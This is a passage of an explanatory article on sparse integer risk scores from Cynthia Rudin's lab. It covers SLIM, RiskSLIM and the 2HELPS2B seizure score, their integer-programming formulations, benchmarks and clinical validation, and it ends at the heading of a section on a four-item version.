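# Sparse integer risk scores from Cynthia Rudin's lab: SLIM, RiskSLIM and FasterRisk

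## Point scores before 2013, and SLIM, the first method to optimise them (2013-2016)

A point score is a predictive model that a person can work out by hand. A doctor or court officer checks a short list of facts about someone, adds a few small whole numbers and reads off a prediction. A well-known example is CHADS2, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. A patient gets 1 point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and 2 points for an earlier stroke or transient ischemic attack, a brief stroke-like episode. Each total corresponds to a one-year stroke risk, from 1.9% at 0 points to 18.2% at 6. A 78-year-old with high blood pressure and none of the other conditions has 2 points, and so a risk of 4.0%.

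In *Optimized Scoring Systems*, Rudin and Ustun trace point scores back to Burgess's 1928 work on parole violation and call CHADS2 arguably the most widely used predictive model in medicine. People can memorise most of these scores and add them up without a calculator.

### Where the points used to come from

Before 2013, the points usually came from expert judgement or from rounded regression coefficients. Brian Gage and colleagues used judgement for CHADS2, which they introduced in *Validation of clinical classification schemes for predicting stroke* (2001). They merged two existing schemes and assigned the points themselves. They checked the result against a registry of patients but did not search for the points that would have predicted strokes best.

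SAPS II, which estimates the risk of death in intensive care, was derived from data. Its developers fitted a logistic regression, a standard model that gives each variable a coefficient and converts the weighted sum into a probability. They then multiplied each coefficient by 10 and rounded it to the nearest whole number. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, object that rounding the best real-valued coefficients does not in general produce the best whole-number ones. Under the SAPS II rule, coefficients of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 3 points. A coefficient of 0.04 becomes 0, so rounding can remove several weak but real signals at once. Rounding can also make a model violate a limit that it met before, such as a cap on false alarms.

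A *scoring system* is a model that adds up a few whole-number points and gives a yes-or-no answer depending on whether the total passes a fixed threshold. A *risk score* converts the total into a probability, as CHADS2 does. *Sparsity*, or model size, is the number of input variables that carry points. The *0-1 loss* is the share of cases that a model classifies wrongly. It can mislead because, if 1% of patients have a heart attack, a model that never predicts one is 99% accurate. So doctors also look at *sensitivity*, the share of true cases that the model flags, and the *false positive rate*, the share of non-cases it flags.

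*Calibration* is agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. If a score is well calibrated, about one in ten of the patients it puts at 10% risk will have the condition. *AUC*, which measures only ranking, is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A score can have a perfect AUC and poor calibration, for instance if every probability it gives is half what it should be.

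Cynthia Rudin, a machine-learning researcher, began this line of work at MIT and continued it at Duke University. Berk Ustun developed SLIM and its successor with her while at MIT. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions seldom need a black box, a model whose workings people cannot read. She relies on an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman that, for many problems, a large number of quite different models predict almost equally well. Rudin and Ustun see no inherent reason why these models should not include one small enough to fit on an index card. They also point to a prisoner with a nearly perfect record who was refused parole because of a miscalculated score from COMPAS, a proprietary model of reoffending, and who had little means of finding out how the score was calculated.

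Breiman's observation makes it plausible that a given problem has a readable model, but doesn't guarantee it. Searching for one is computationally hard.

### What SLIM minimises

Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Predictive Scoring Systems*, proposed to do the search directly. They aimed their Supersparse Linear Integer Model, or SLIM, at datasets with thousands of cases and tens to hundreds of variables, larger than most medical studies. The same three researchers, in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (2013), presented it as an off-the-shelf tool with uses in medicine and criminology. In the fuller treatment by Ustun and Rudin, SLIM looks for the whole-number points, usually between −10 and 10, that make this sum as small as possible:

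share of cases misclassified + C₀ × (number of variables with points) + ε × (sum of the points, ignoring signs)

The first term is the 0-1 loss, which counts each misclassified case as one error, however wrong the prediction is. Most methods replace it with a smoother penalty that is easier to minimise, but that penalty lets a single badly misclassified case have a large effect on the whole model.

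Because the first term is a share of cases, C₀ is the most accuracy that the user will give up to drop a variable. With C₀ at 0.01 and 1,000 training cases, a variable is kept only if it corrects more than ten errors. If C₀ is smaller than 1 divided by the product of the number of cases and the number of variables, the total penalty for using every variable is less than the penalty for one error, so the result is the most accurate score that the permitted points allow. Users can also set a separate C₀ for each variable, for instance to discourage the use of one that has many missing values.

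The last term only breaks ties, in favour of smaller points. With a threshold of 0, points of 2 and 2 give the same answers as points of 1 and 1, so the first two terms are equal for both. The factor ε is so small that the penalty on all the points together never outweighs the penalty for one misclassified case or one extra variable. The resulting points are coprime, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides them all.

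### Turning errors into an integer program

An integer program is an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and commercial software exists to solve it. To use that software, Ustun and Rudin had to write "this patient is misclassified" as a linear inequality. They give each patient a variable ψ that can only be 0 or 1 and require

M × ψ ≥ γ − y × s

Here s is the patient's total minus the threshold, y is +1 for a true case and −1 for a non-case, and γ is a small margin such as 0.1. If a patient with the disease has a total 2 above the threshold, the right-hand side is −1.9 and ψ can stay at 0. If the total is 3 below, the right-hand side is 3.1, so ψ has to be 1, which adds an error to the objective. M is a constant large enough for the inequality to hold whenever ψ is 1, which is why textbooks call this a Big-M constraint.

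The size of M affects how easily a solution can be proved optimal. A solver begins by dropping the whole-number requirement, because the relaxed problem is easy to solve and its answer is a lower bound on the loss of any whole-number solution. With M at 1,000, the misclassified patient above needs a ψ of only 0.0031, so the mistake adds very little to the relaxed loss and the bound is nearly useless. Because SLIM's points have a fixed range, its designers can calculate the smallest M that works for each patient, which tightens the bound. The optimality gap is the distance between the best solution found and the bound, and a gap of zero proves that no permitted set of points does better.

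Doctors' requirements can be added as constraints. To cap the false positive rate at 20%, one requires that the ψ values of the non-cases average at most 0.20. A second set of 0-or-1 variables records which inputs have points, and limiting their sum to 5 limits the model to five inputs. If hypertension must not lower the predicted risk, its points must be at least 0. A rule like "use heart attack or hypertension only if stroke is in the model" can also be written in one line. Ordinary methods have few such controls, so their users train many models and keep one that meets the requirements.

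Does the restriction to small whole numbers cost accuracy? Ustun and Rudin prove that it need not, provided the points may be large enough. Take any linear classifier with real-valued coefficients. Some whole-number classifier with points between −Λ and Λ makes no more training errors, as long as

Λ > (X × √P) / (2 × γ_min)

where P is the number of variables, X is the length of the longest data vector and γ_min is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest case. The proof rounds the coefficients on a grid fine enough that no case crosses the boundary. Ignoring the k − 1 nearest cases allows smaller points, at a cost of at most k − 1 extra errors.

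The guarantee is loose for scores that people use in practice. With 33 yes-or-no variables and a nearest case at distance 0.1, it can require points above 165, so whether points up to 10 are enough has to be tested by experiment.

Another bound favours small points, because a method with fewer models to choose from is less able to fit noise. With probability 1 − δ, the error on new cases exceeds the training error by at most √((log K − log δ) / 2N), where K is the number of possible models and N the number of cases. There are about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ possible models with five variables out of 33, points from −10 to 10 and thresholds from −100 to 100. For 1,922 patients, the margin is just under 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, which is respectable for a worst-case guarantee.

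Ustun and Rudin also shorten the computation by discarding training cases that every optimal model must classify the same way. To find them, they solve an easier version of the problem, then solve it again for each case, forcing that case to take the opposite label. If the resulting solution is so poor that no optimal model could assign that label, they discard the case. On a set of 250 firms, some of them bankrupt, this removed over 40% of the data when they started from a trivial solution and over 80% when they started from a good one, without changing the optimum.

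### The sleep apnea score

The most detailed test came from the sleep laboratory of Massachusetts General Hospital. The data covered 1,922 patients and 33 yes-or-no variables, and 76.9% of the patients had obstructive sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The doctors asked for the highest possible sensitivity with at most 20% false positives, at most five variables, and signs that agreed with medical knowledge. Ustun and Rudin solved the program for an hour and got this:

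| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |
| **Predict sleep apnea if the total is over** | **1** |

The score flags a 45-year-old man with a body mass index of 32 and normal blood pressure, who gets 2 points. It also flags a 66-year-old woman with hypertension and an index of 27, who gets 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 points.

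The doctors who worked on the project also put the score into words. Their rule for men correctly says that any one of age 60 or over, hypertension or a body mass index of at least 30 is enough. By the points, a woman is positive if she has any two of age 60 or over, hypertension and an index of at least 40. The doctors' rule instead requires the index of 40 plus one of the other two, which leaves out the 66-year-old above. The journal version has the same wording. The mistake is small, but the score has only five items and the doctors knew it well. People can misstate a score even when they can read it, but anyone can find the mistake by adding up the points.

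The comparison covered eight other methods. Three are forms of logistic regression. Lasso drives many coefficients to zero, ridge shrinks them but generally keeps them all, and Elastic Net mixes the two. Others include a support vector machine, which is a standard black box, and CART, which builds decision trees. The rates below are averages over ten rounds. In each round, the model was trained on nine tenths of the patients and tested on the remaining tenth.

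| Method | Model size | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 5 | 61.4% | 20.9% |
| Lasso | 3 | 29.3% | 8.6% |
| Elastic Net | 3 | 44.2% | 18.8% |
| Ridge | 30 | 66.0% | 20.6% |
| Support vector machine (curved boundary) | 33 | 64.3% | 20.8% |
| CART | 8 leaves | 93.0% | 70.4% |

Only SLIM, Lasso and Elastic Net met all the doctors' requirements, and SLIM was far more sensitive than the other two. The gap in sensitivity somewhat overstates SLIM's advantage over Lasso, because the Lasso model also produced far fewer false positives. Still, Ustun and Rudin found SLIM ahead at every false positive rate when they held the size limit and the signs fixed, and Lasso and Elastic Net needed at least eight variables to match its sensitivity. SLIM needed one setting, while only 4.8% of the 39,000 Lasso settings they tried met every requirement.

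Ridge regression used 30 coefficients, which exceeded the size limit, and detected 4.6 percentage points more of the apnea cases than the short score did. That is about 68 of the roughly 1,480 patients with apnea. A hospital could reasonably choose either model.

The final model met the 20% cap on the training data, with a false positive rate of 19.6%. On patients outside the training data, the rate averaged 20.9% and ranged from 15.0% to 30.4% across test rounds. The integer program enforces the cap only on the training patients. Each test round also had only about 44 patients without apnea, so one extra false alarm raised the rate by more than two percentage points. Anyone with a strict limit would do well to set the cap below it.

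A companion clinical paper by Ustun and colleagues argued that medical history predicts sleep apnea better than reported symptoms do. According to *A Survey on Recent Advances in Machine Learning Based Sleep Apnea Detection*, SLIM made a similar trade-off in detecting apnea, with a sensitivity of 64.2% and 23% false positives.

### Eight public datasets and 33,796 prisoners

Ustun and Rudin also ran SLIM on eight public datasets, from breast cancer biopsies to spam, with at most ten minutes per integer program. On the biopsies, SLIM and Lasso both had a test error of 3.4%, but SLIM used two variables and Lasso used nine. SLIM separated poisonous from edible mushrooms without error using seven variables, while Lasso used 21. On spam, SLIM had an error of 6.3% against Lasso's 10.0%, but its model had 34 variables, too many to add up mentally. On heart disease, SLIM did slightly worse, with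 an error of 16.5% using three variables against 15.2% for Lasso using twelve, but with only 303 patients that difference could easily be due to chance. Lasso tended to be more accurate at larger model sizes, which they attributed to SLIM's whole-number restriction.

The study closest to Rudin's argument about courts is *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (Zeng, Ustun and Rudin, 2015). It used records of 33,796 prisoners released in 15 US states in 1994 to predict six kinds of arrest within three years. The 48 yes-or-no variables included age, criminal history and time served, but not race. SLIM could use at most eight variables, while the eight rival methods had no such limit.

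| Arrest for | Share arrested | AUC, SLIM | AUC, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence | 59.0% | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Drug offence | 20.0% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| General violence | 19.1% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Domestic violence | 3.5% | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Sexual violence | 3.0% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Fatal violence | 0.7% | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The loss is one or two hundredths for five of the six outcomes. The exception is fatal violence, for which random forests, a black-box method popular in criminology, did no better than guessing.

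A yes-or-no rule gives only one pair of sensitivity and false positive rate, so Zeng and colleagues trained 19 models per method and outcome, varying the weight on missed cases, and drew the curve through them. An AUC of 0.72 therefore describes 19 SLIM scores together. Rudin and Ustun print one of these scores, which has five items: 2 points for release at age 18 to 24, 2 for five or more prior arrests, 1 for a prior misdemeanour arrest, and −1 each for no prior arrests and for release at 40 or over. It predicts an arrest when the total is above 1. It flags 76.6% of those whom the police arrested again and 44.5% of those whom they did not.

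That is a poor basis for imprisoning anyone, and the black-box models were hardly better. The study supports the claim that simple and complex models perform about equally well on this dataset. The records had almost nothing on education, employment or family, and richer data might improve a complex model's predictions more. Reducing every variable to yes or no might also have favoured the simple models. Zeng and colleagues checked this by putting continuous variables back and found mostly minor changes, though the support vector machine improved by 7.7% on fatal violence.

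### What SLIM cannot do

SLIM gives no probabilities, so a man with every item on the apnea list, who scores 12, gets the same "yes" as a man with only a high body mass index, who scores 2. Zeng and colleagues defend this, arguing that users of probability tools often pick arbitrary cut-offs for "low", "medium" and "high" risk, which makes errors hard to count, whereas anyone can check the error rates of a yes-or-no rule. But a doctor weighing a treatment usually wants to know how large the risk is, so RiskSLIM later replaced the 0-1 loss with the logistic loss, a penalty on predicted probabilities.

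Each SLIM score is also built for a single operating point. A clinic that wants 10% false positives instead of 20% must solve a new integer program, and the resulting score may have different items and points. Ustun and Rudin had to train 19 more models to draw the ROC curve for sleep apnea.

The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. A solver that runs out of time returns the best score it has found and a bound on how much better any other could be. Ustun and Rudin reported certificates of optimality for all the models on four of the eight public datasets. For the prisoners, Zeng and colleagues gave the solver four hours per problem, kept 500 candidate scores each time and improved the points of each one separately.

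## RiskSLIM: from a yes-or-no answer to a probability (2016-2019)

A yes-or-no rule suits one decision with one cut-off, but doctors often make several decisions about the same patient. They might keep monitoring someone with a 10% risk of a complication, but give a drug with serious side effects only if the risk is at least 50%. A doctor who knows the probability can set a separate cut-off for each decision, and can change it later if monitors run short, without needing a new model. The probabilities have to be well calibrated, though. If patients with a predicted risk of 50% really have a risk of 15%, many of them will get a drug they don't need.

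In the preprint *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) proposed RiskSLIM (Risk-calibrated Supersparse Linear Integer Model), a method that learns such probabilities from data. A conference paper, *Optimized risk scores*, followed in 2017, and then the journal version of the preprint (Ustun and Rudin, 2019). Most point scores in medicine and criminal justice are risk scores. In *risk-slim*, the public software package for the method, Ustun points to more than 500 medical ones on the website MDCalc alone. Researchers have used RiskSLIM to build 2HELPS2B, which estimates seizure risk in hospital patients, and a screening questionnaire for adult ADHD.

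### What a point is worth

A RiskSLIM score converts points into a probability with the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

where s is the person's points plus an intercept, a whole number that is the same for everyone. Ustun and Rudin trained the following score on US census records from 1994. It estimates the probability that someone earns over $50,000 a year.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Married | 3 |
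| Reported capital gains | 2 |
| Age 22 to 29 | −1 |
| High school diploma as highest qualification | −2 |
| No high school diploma | −3 |

| Total | −4 to −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | under 5% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

The card omits the intercept, −2, because the row of risks already accounts for it. A married 45-year-old graduate without capital gains has 3 points, so s is 1 and the probability is 73.1%. At age 25, the same person would have 2 points and a probability of 50%.

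Under this formula, the odds, which are the probability of the outcome divided by the probability of its absence, equal exp(s), so each additional point multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. The odds are 1 to 1 at 2 points (a probability of 50%), 2.7 to 1 at 3 points (73.1%) and 7.4 to 1 at 4 points (88.1%). The 3 points for marriage multiply the odds by about 20.

This scale is coarse. If a symptom multiplies the odds by 1.5, it should get about 0.4 points, but the score has to use 0 or 1. The intercept is also a whole number, so the only risks that any RiskSLIM score with yes-or-no items can predict are 4.7%, 11.9%, 26.9%, 50% and so on, which rules out a risk of 60%.

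### The risk score problem

To find the points, RiskSLIM minimises

average logistic loss + C₀ × (number of variables with points)

over whole-number points in a small range, such as −5 to 5. Ustun and Rudin call this the risk score problem. The logistic loss of one case is log(1 + exp(−y × s)), where y is +1 if the outcome occurred and −1 if it did not. This equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Someone with a predicted risk of 88.1% adds 0.13 to the loss if the outcome occurs and 2.13 if it does not. A prediction of 50% adds 0.69 either way.

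The logistic loss favours calibrated models because its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. This gives good calibration if the true risk roughly follows the curve in the formula. With five whole-number items, the risk may not follow that curve, so calibration still needs to be tested on real data.

C₀ works as it does in SLIM, except that it is now measured in average logistic loss, and few doctors could choose a value in that unit. It is easier to cap the number of variables and make C₀ tiny. Ustun and Rudin used 0.000001 in their benchmark. An analyst who does not know how many variables to allow can solve the problem once for each cap and compare the results.

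RiskSLIM allows constraints like SLIM's, as well as constraints on the predicted probabilities. For example, doctors might require a predicted risk of at least 90% for any man with hypertension. A risk of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so s must be at least log 9, or about 2.2. Because the intercept and points are integers, those for "male" and "hypertension" plus the intercept must add up to at least 3 for a man with no other items.

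SLIM remains the better choice when only one cut-off matters, because a RiskSLIM score has to do reasonably well at all of them.

### Replacing a curve with flat planes

The solvers that Ustun and Rudin used for SLIM need a linear objective, but the logistic loss is curved. Commercial solvers for curved problems with whole-number unknowns spend much of their time recalculating the loss over the whole dataset. In tests with a six-hour limit, they could handle only small problems.

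Cutting planes offer a way round this. The logistic loss is shaped like a bowl, so a flat plane that touches it at one point lies on or below it everywhere else. Each such plane is a "cut". The highest of several cuts forms a faceted bowl underneath the real one, and an ordinary integer-programming solver can minimise that. The standard algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Find the whole-number points that minimise the faceted bowl plus the size penalty.
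2. Record that minimum as a lower bound, since the true objective is nowhere below the approximation.
3. Calculate the true loss at those points, and keep the score if it is the best so far.
4. Add a cut there, and stop when the best score meets the lower bound.

This can take only a few cuts. Suppose a score has one item and no intercept, and 7 of the 10 patients with that item are ill. The item can be worth −5 to 5 points, and the first cut touches the loss at 0 points.

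| Cuts at | Best points under the approximation | Lower bound | True loss at those points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −0.31 | 1.51 |
| 0 and 5 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 0, 5 and 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

With one cut, the approximation is a straight line sloping downwards, so the algorithm picks the largest value in the range. With the second cut, it picks 1 point. After the third, the bound equals the true loss, which proves that 1 point is best. The score predicts 73.1% for patients whose actual rate is 70%.

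The algorithm uses the data only to calculate new cuts, and the solver itself does not use the patient records. The time needed to calculate a cut grows in proportion to the number of cases. In Ustun and Rudin's later benchmark, calculating the cuts took less than 1% of the running time on every dataset.

### Why the standard method stalls

In step 1, the algorithm must solve an integer program to proven optimality in every round, and each added cut makes the next program harder to solve. Stopping the solver early doesn't help, because a solution not proven optimal gives no valid lower bound. Its value could lie above the true optimum, and the algorithm would then halt and certify a suboptimal score as optimal.

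Ustun and Rudin demonstrated the problem on synthetic data with 20 variables and 50,000 cases. They deliberately made the data difficult by adding noisy copies of nine variables from a breast cancer dataset, so that many scores were almost equally good. The standard method stalled at iteration 86. Its best score after six hours was still poor, because 85 flat planes only crudely approximate a curved surface in 20 dimensions.

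Their alternative, the *lattice cutting plane algorithm*, relies on branch and bound, a procedure that integer-programming solvers use internally. As with SLIM, the solver first allows fractional points to get a lower bound. If hypertension comes out at 2.4 points, the solver splits the problem into one part where hypertension has at most 2 points and another where it has at least 3. Each part has its own bound, and the solver can discard a part once its bound is worse than the best score found so far.

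The standard method runs such a search to the end, adds one cut and starts another search, whereas the lattice algorithm adds cuts during a single search. Whenever the search reaches a set of whole-number points, the algorithm calculates the true loss there and adds a cut that applies to all the remaining parts. It therefore doesn't have to finish solving an integer program to improve its approximation of the loss. The smallest bound among the unexplored parts is always a valid lower bound for the whole problem, even if the user stops the search early.

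On the same synthetic data, the lattice algorithm found a score with a loss within 10% of the optimum after nine minutes and 4,655 cuts. Ustun and Rudin report in the preprint that it reached the optimal score after 234 minutes and 11,665 cuts, then spent the rest of the six hours narrowing the gap. Thousands of cuts do not slow the search much, because the solver uses a few relevant cuts and checks the full set only when it reaches a whole-number solution. Across synthetic problems with up to 30 variables and 5 million cases, the algorithm nearly always found an optimal or near-optimal score, while the standard method began to stall at 15 variables.

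No theorem guarantees this speed. The proven limit on the number of cuts is the number of permitted models, which exceeds 10²⁸ for the 20-variable problem.

Three additions speed up the search:

- **Sequential rounding** turns fractional points into whole ones. Ordinary rounding treats each coefficient separately. Sequential rounding tries every remaining coefficient both up and down, keeps the single change that gives the lowest loss, and repeats. Later choices can then make up for earlier ones. For 20 variables this takes a few hundred calculations of the loss, out of about two million possible roundings.
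- **Polishing**, or discrete coordinate descent, starts from a whole-number score. It makes the best change to any single item and continues until no single change helps. A better score may still exist that differs in two items at once.
- **Bound tightening** uses what the solver already knows to rule out models. Suppose the best score so far has an objective of 0.50, the loss cannot be lower than 0.40, and C₀ is 0.02. The optimal score then has at most (0.50 − 0.40) / 0.02 = 5 variables.

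### Six datasets

Ustun and Rudin compared RiskSLIM with six ways of rounding a logistic regression. Every score could use at most five variables, with points from −5 to 5, and RiskSLIM could run for up to 20 minutes per problem. Besides the census records, the data covered mammograms, mushrooms, spam, telemarketing calls and 22,530 released prisoners from the records that Zeng and colleagues used.

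Three of the methods compared with RiskSLIM imitate common practice. Simple rounding takes one good logistic regression and rounds each coefficient to the nearest whole number. Rescaled rounding first scales the coefficients so that the largest is 5, then rounds them. Unit weighting replaces every coefficient with 1 or −1. The other three methods were new, and Ustun and Rudin called them pooled methods. They round the coefficients of 1,100 different logistic regressions and keep the best result. Two of them also polish each score.

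To measure calibration, they grouped people by their score and used

calibration error = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − p̄ₛ|

where n is the number of people, pᵢ is the predicted risk of person i and p̄ₛ is the observed share of positive outcomes among people with the same score. If 100 people have a predicted risk of 50% and an observed rate of 40%, and the predictions for another 300 are exactly right, the error is 2.5%.

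A model can do well on this measure without distinguishing between people. On the telemarketing data, simple rounding removed every variable and predicted 11.9% for everybody. The true rate was 11.3%, so the calibration error on the training data was close to zero. Each cell below therefore also gives the AUC. Both figures are averages over people who were not in the training data.

| Dataset | Simple rounding | Pooled rounding with polishing | RiskSLIM | RiskSLIM's optimality gap |
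|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10.5%, 0.787 | 3.1%, 0.854 | 2.6%, 0.854 | 9.7% |
| Mammograms | 10.5%, 0.832 | 7.1%, 0.841 | 5.0%, 0.843 | 0.0% |
| Mushrooms | 22.1%, 0.890 | 4.6%, 0.986 | 1.8%, 0.989 | 0.0% |
| Rearrest | 7.3%, 0.555 | 1.4%, 0.676 | 2.4%, 0.699 | 3.9% |
| Spam | 15.0%, 0.620 | 16.3%, 0.913 | 11.7%, 0.928 | 27.8% |
| Telemarketing | 2.6%, 0.574 | 1.3%, 0.760 | 1.3%, 0.760 | 3.5% |

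RiskSLIM clearly beats simple rounding, which tends to drop variables with small coefficients. Rescaling the coefficients before rounding keeps more of these variables and ranks people better, but it badly distorts the predicted probabilities. Tripling the coefficients, for example, raises a predicted risk of 73% to 95%. On the rearrest data, rescaled rounding had a respectable AUC of 0.692 but a calibration error of 24.2%.

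That last comparison is somewhat unfair to existing practice. The risks printed with CHADS2 are observed stroke rates, so stretched coefficients could not have distorted them in this way. Ustun and Rudin found that refitting the curve that turns scores into probabilities improved the calibration of the rounded scores, but it could not restore lost variables or fix cases where people with a higher score had a lower observed risk. They also acknowledge that real developers use more human judgement to choose variables and scaling factors than these imitations involve.

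The pooled methods are the more serious competition, and Ustun and Rudin claim slightly more against them than their results support. They write that all their models were "certifiably optimal or had small optimality gaps". The gap, as a share of the objective, was zero on two datasets and under 4% on two more, but it was 27.8% on spam. They also write that RiskSLIM reached a lower loss than the pooled methods. On income, however, pooled rounding with polishing had a training loss of 0.383 against RiskSLIM's 0.385. The difference has no practical importance, but it proves that RiskSLIM had not found the best permitted score in its 20 minutes. On telemarketing, the two pooled methods with polishing matched RiskSLIM on loss, calibration error and AUC. The claim that RiskSLIM had the best AUC on five of six datasets is correct only if ties on income and telemarketing are counted.

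Much of the gain over common practice therefore comes from trying many models and choosing points by their effect on the loss. On the income dataset, pooling alone cut the calibration error from 10.5% to 3.0%. The exact search added more on the other datasets, most visibly on rearrest and spam. On rearrest, it raised the AUC from 0.676 to 0.699. The exact search also needed no tuning, and Ustun and Rudin found that its advantage grew when doctors imposed many constraints, as they did for a seizure score.

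The rearrest result allows a rough comparison with SLIM. Zeng and colleagues used 19 SLIM scores to get an AUC of 0.72 for any offence. On similar data, a single five-item RiskSLIM score reaches 0.70 and can be used at every cut-off.

Unlike the earlier study of prisoners, this benchmark includes no random forest or other black-box model. It shows that RiskSLIM is a good way to build a point score, but not whether a point score is good enough for the task.

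### What a certificate is good for

Suppose a hospital asks for a score with at most five items and the result is disappointing. Either the requirements are too strict or the search missed a better score. Analysts using rounding methods cannot tell which, so they may drop a harmless requirement or keep looking for a score that does not exist.

The mammogram score has an optimality gap of zero, which means that no other score within the same limits on items and points has a lower loss on the training data. Its AUC was 0.849 in training and 0.843 on new cases, so overfitting is not a problem either. Lowering the training loss would require allowing more items or larger points, or collecting other information about the patients.

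By contrast, the spam score had a loss of 0.349 and an optimality gap of 27.8%, so the best possible loss could be as low as 0.252. Its calibration error of 11.7% may be due to using only five variables or to stopping the search after 20 minutes. Spam was hard partly because its variables are word frequencies instead of yes-or-no facts. Strongly correlated variables also slow the proof of optimality, since they produce many scores of nearly equal quality.

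An analyst can also use certificates to measure how much a single requirement increases the loss. The analyst solves the problem with and without the requirement, and if both gaps are zero, the difference in loss is due to the requirement alone. Ustun and Rudin's medical collaborators used certified scores in this way to decide whether a score for predicting seizures should have four or five items.

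The proof of optimality applies only to the training loss. On the mammogram data, rescaled rounding ranked new patients slightly better than RiskSLIM's certified optimum, with an AUC of 0.846 against 0.843. But rounding's calibration error was 16.2%, more than three times RiskSLIM's, so a doctor who needs probabilities would still choose the RiskSLIM score.

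## 2HELPS2B: a seizure score built in 2017, and its record in hospitals since

Kalkach-Aparicio, Fatima and colleagues (2024) write in *Seizure Assessment and Forecasting With Efficient Rapid-EEG* that about 30% of critically ill patients have seizures, and that more than half of the seizures cause no obvious signs. Continuous EEG can reveal these hidden seizures by recording the brain's electrical activity through the scalp for hours or days. But it requires machines, technicians and specialist readers, and even highly developed hospitals cannot meet the demand, so doctors have to decide whom to monitor and when to stop.

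Aaron Struck, a neurologist at the University of Wisconsin, and Brandon Westover, who directed the critical care EEG monitoring service at Massachusetts General Hospital, wanted a point score for that decision. Struck told Ken Kingery, in Duke University's *Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives*, that they "got stuck" with traditional methods and then started working with Rudin and Ustun. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) used RiskSLIM to build the score, 2HELPS2B, from 5,427 recordings of 4,772 patients (*Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*).

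### The six items

The recordings came from Emory University Hospital, Brigham and Women's Hospital and Yale University Hospital. Each lasted more than six hours, and 12.5% of them contained a seizure. (The published counts don't quite fit together. The 719 recordings with a seizure are 12.5% of the 5,742 recordings in the calibration chart, but 13.2% of 5,427.) The 24 candidate variables included diagnoses such as stroke as well as EEG patterns. RiskSLIM could use at most six variables, with points from −10 to 10, and chose these:

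| Part of the name | Item | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2H | A rhythmic or periodic pattern faster than 2 Hz, or twice a second | 1 |
| E | Sporadic epileptiform discharges | 1 |
| L | Lateralized periodic discharges, lateralized rhythmic delta activity or bilateral independent periodic discharges | 1 |
| P | "Plus" features | 1 |
| S | Any earlier seizure, recent or long ago | 1 |
| 2B | Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

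Epileptiform discharges are spikes or sharp waves in the recording, and sporadic ones occur at irregular intervals. Periodic discharges recur at regular intervals. Rhythmic delta activity is a run of slow waves with no gaps between them. Lateralized patterns occur on one side of the brain, while bilateral independent discharges occur on both sides but are not synchronized. A pattern has plus features if rhythmic, sharp or fast activity is superimposed on it.

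*Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines brief rhythmic discharges as runs of at least six regular waves at more than 4 Hz, lasting between half a second and ten seconds. Longer runs generally count as seizures. In the 2017 data, only 3.2% of recordings had these brief discharges, but 69% of those recordings also had a seizure. Seizures also occurred in 44% of recordings with lateralized periodic discharges and 23% of recordings from patients with an earlier seizure.

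Consider a patient with a brain haemorrhage whose arm twitched rhythmically before the recording, which suggests a seizure. The EEG shows lateralized periodic discharges once a second. The patient gets 1 point for the suspected seizure and 1 for the discharges. The intercept is −3, so

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2 − 3))) = 26.9%

If the reader also finds a brief rhythmic discharge, the total rises to 4 points and the risk to 73.1%.

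Doctors could easily mistake the risks printed with the score for observed rates, as on the CHADS2 card, but they are values of this formula. They came close to the observed rates at most totals. The largest gap was at 2 points, where the formula gives 27% and 34% of the recordings had a seizure. In cross-validation, the AUC was 0.819 and the calibration error was 2.7%. (The clinical papers on 2HELPS2B square the differences before averaging them, so their calibration errors are not directly comparable with those in RiskSLIM's benchmark.)

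Struck and colleagues also fitted a penalised logistic regression under the same limits. It ranked patients equally well, with an AUC of 0.821, but its calibration error was 8.9%. Without the limits, the regression used 21 variables and reached an AUC of 0.837 and a calibration error of 2.0%. The short score's AUC was about 0.02 lower than that of the unrestricted regression.

### Three hospitals and no time window

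Struck and colleagues name three hospitals as the source of the recordings. They counted any seizure during a recording and set no time window, and their database did not include the length of each recording. The 72-hour window that some users quote comes from a later validation study. Ustun and Rudin later wrote that the same recordings came from 41 hospitals and that the outcome was a seizure in the next 24 hours.

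The EEG patterns and the seizures also came from the same recording. Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020) confirm this in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk*, where they scored entire recordings to replicate the original method. A pattern that first appeared after a seizure could therefore still add points. So the 2017 results show which patterns occur with seizures, but not how well a doctor could have predicted the seizures. The 2017 paper recommended calculating the score at the first reading, usually within half an hour, and updating it after six to eight hours. That advice relied on earlier research into how soon abnormal patterns appear.

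### A four-item version

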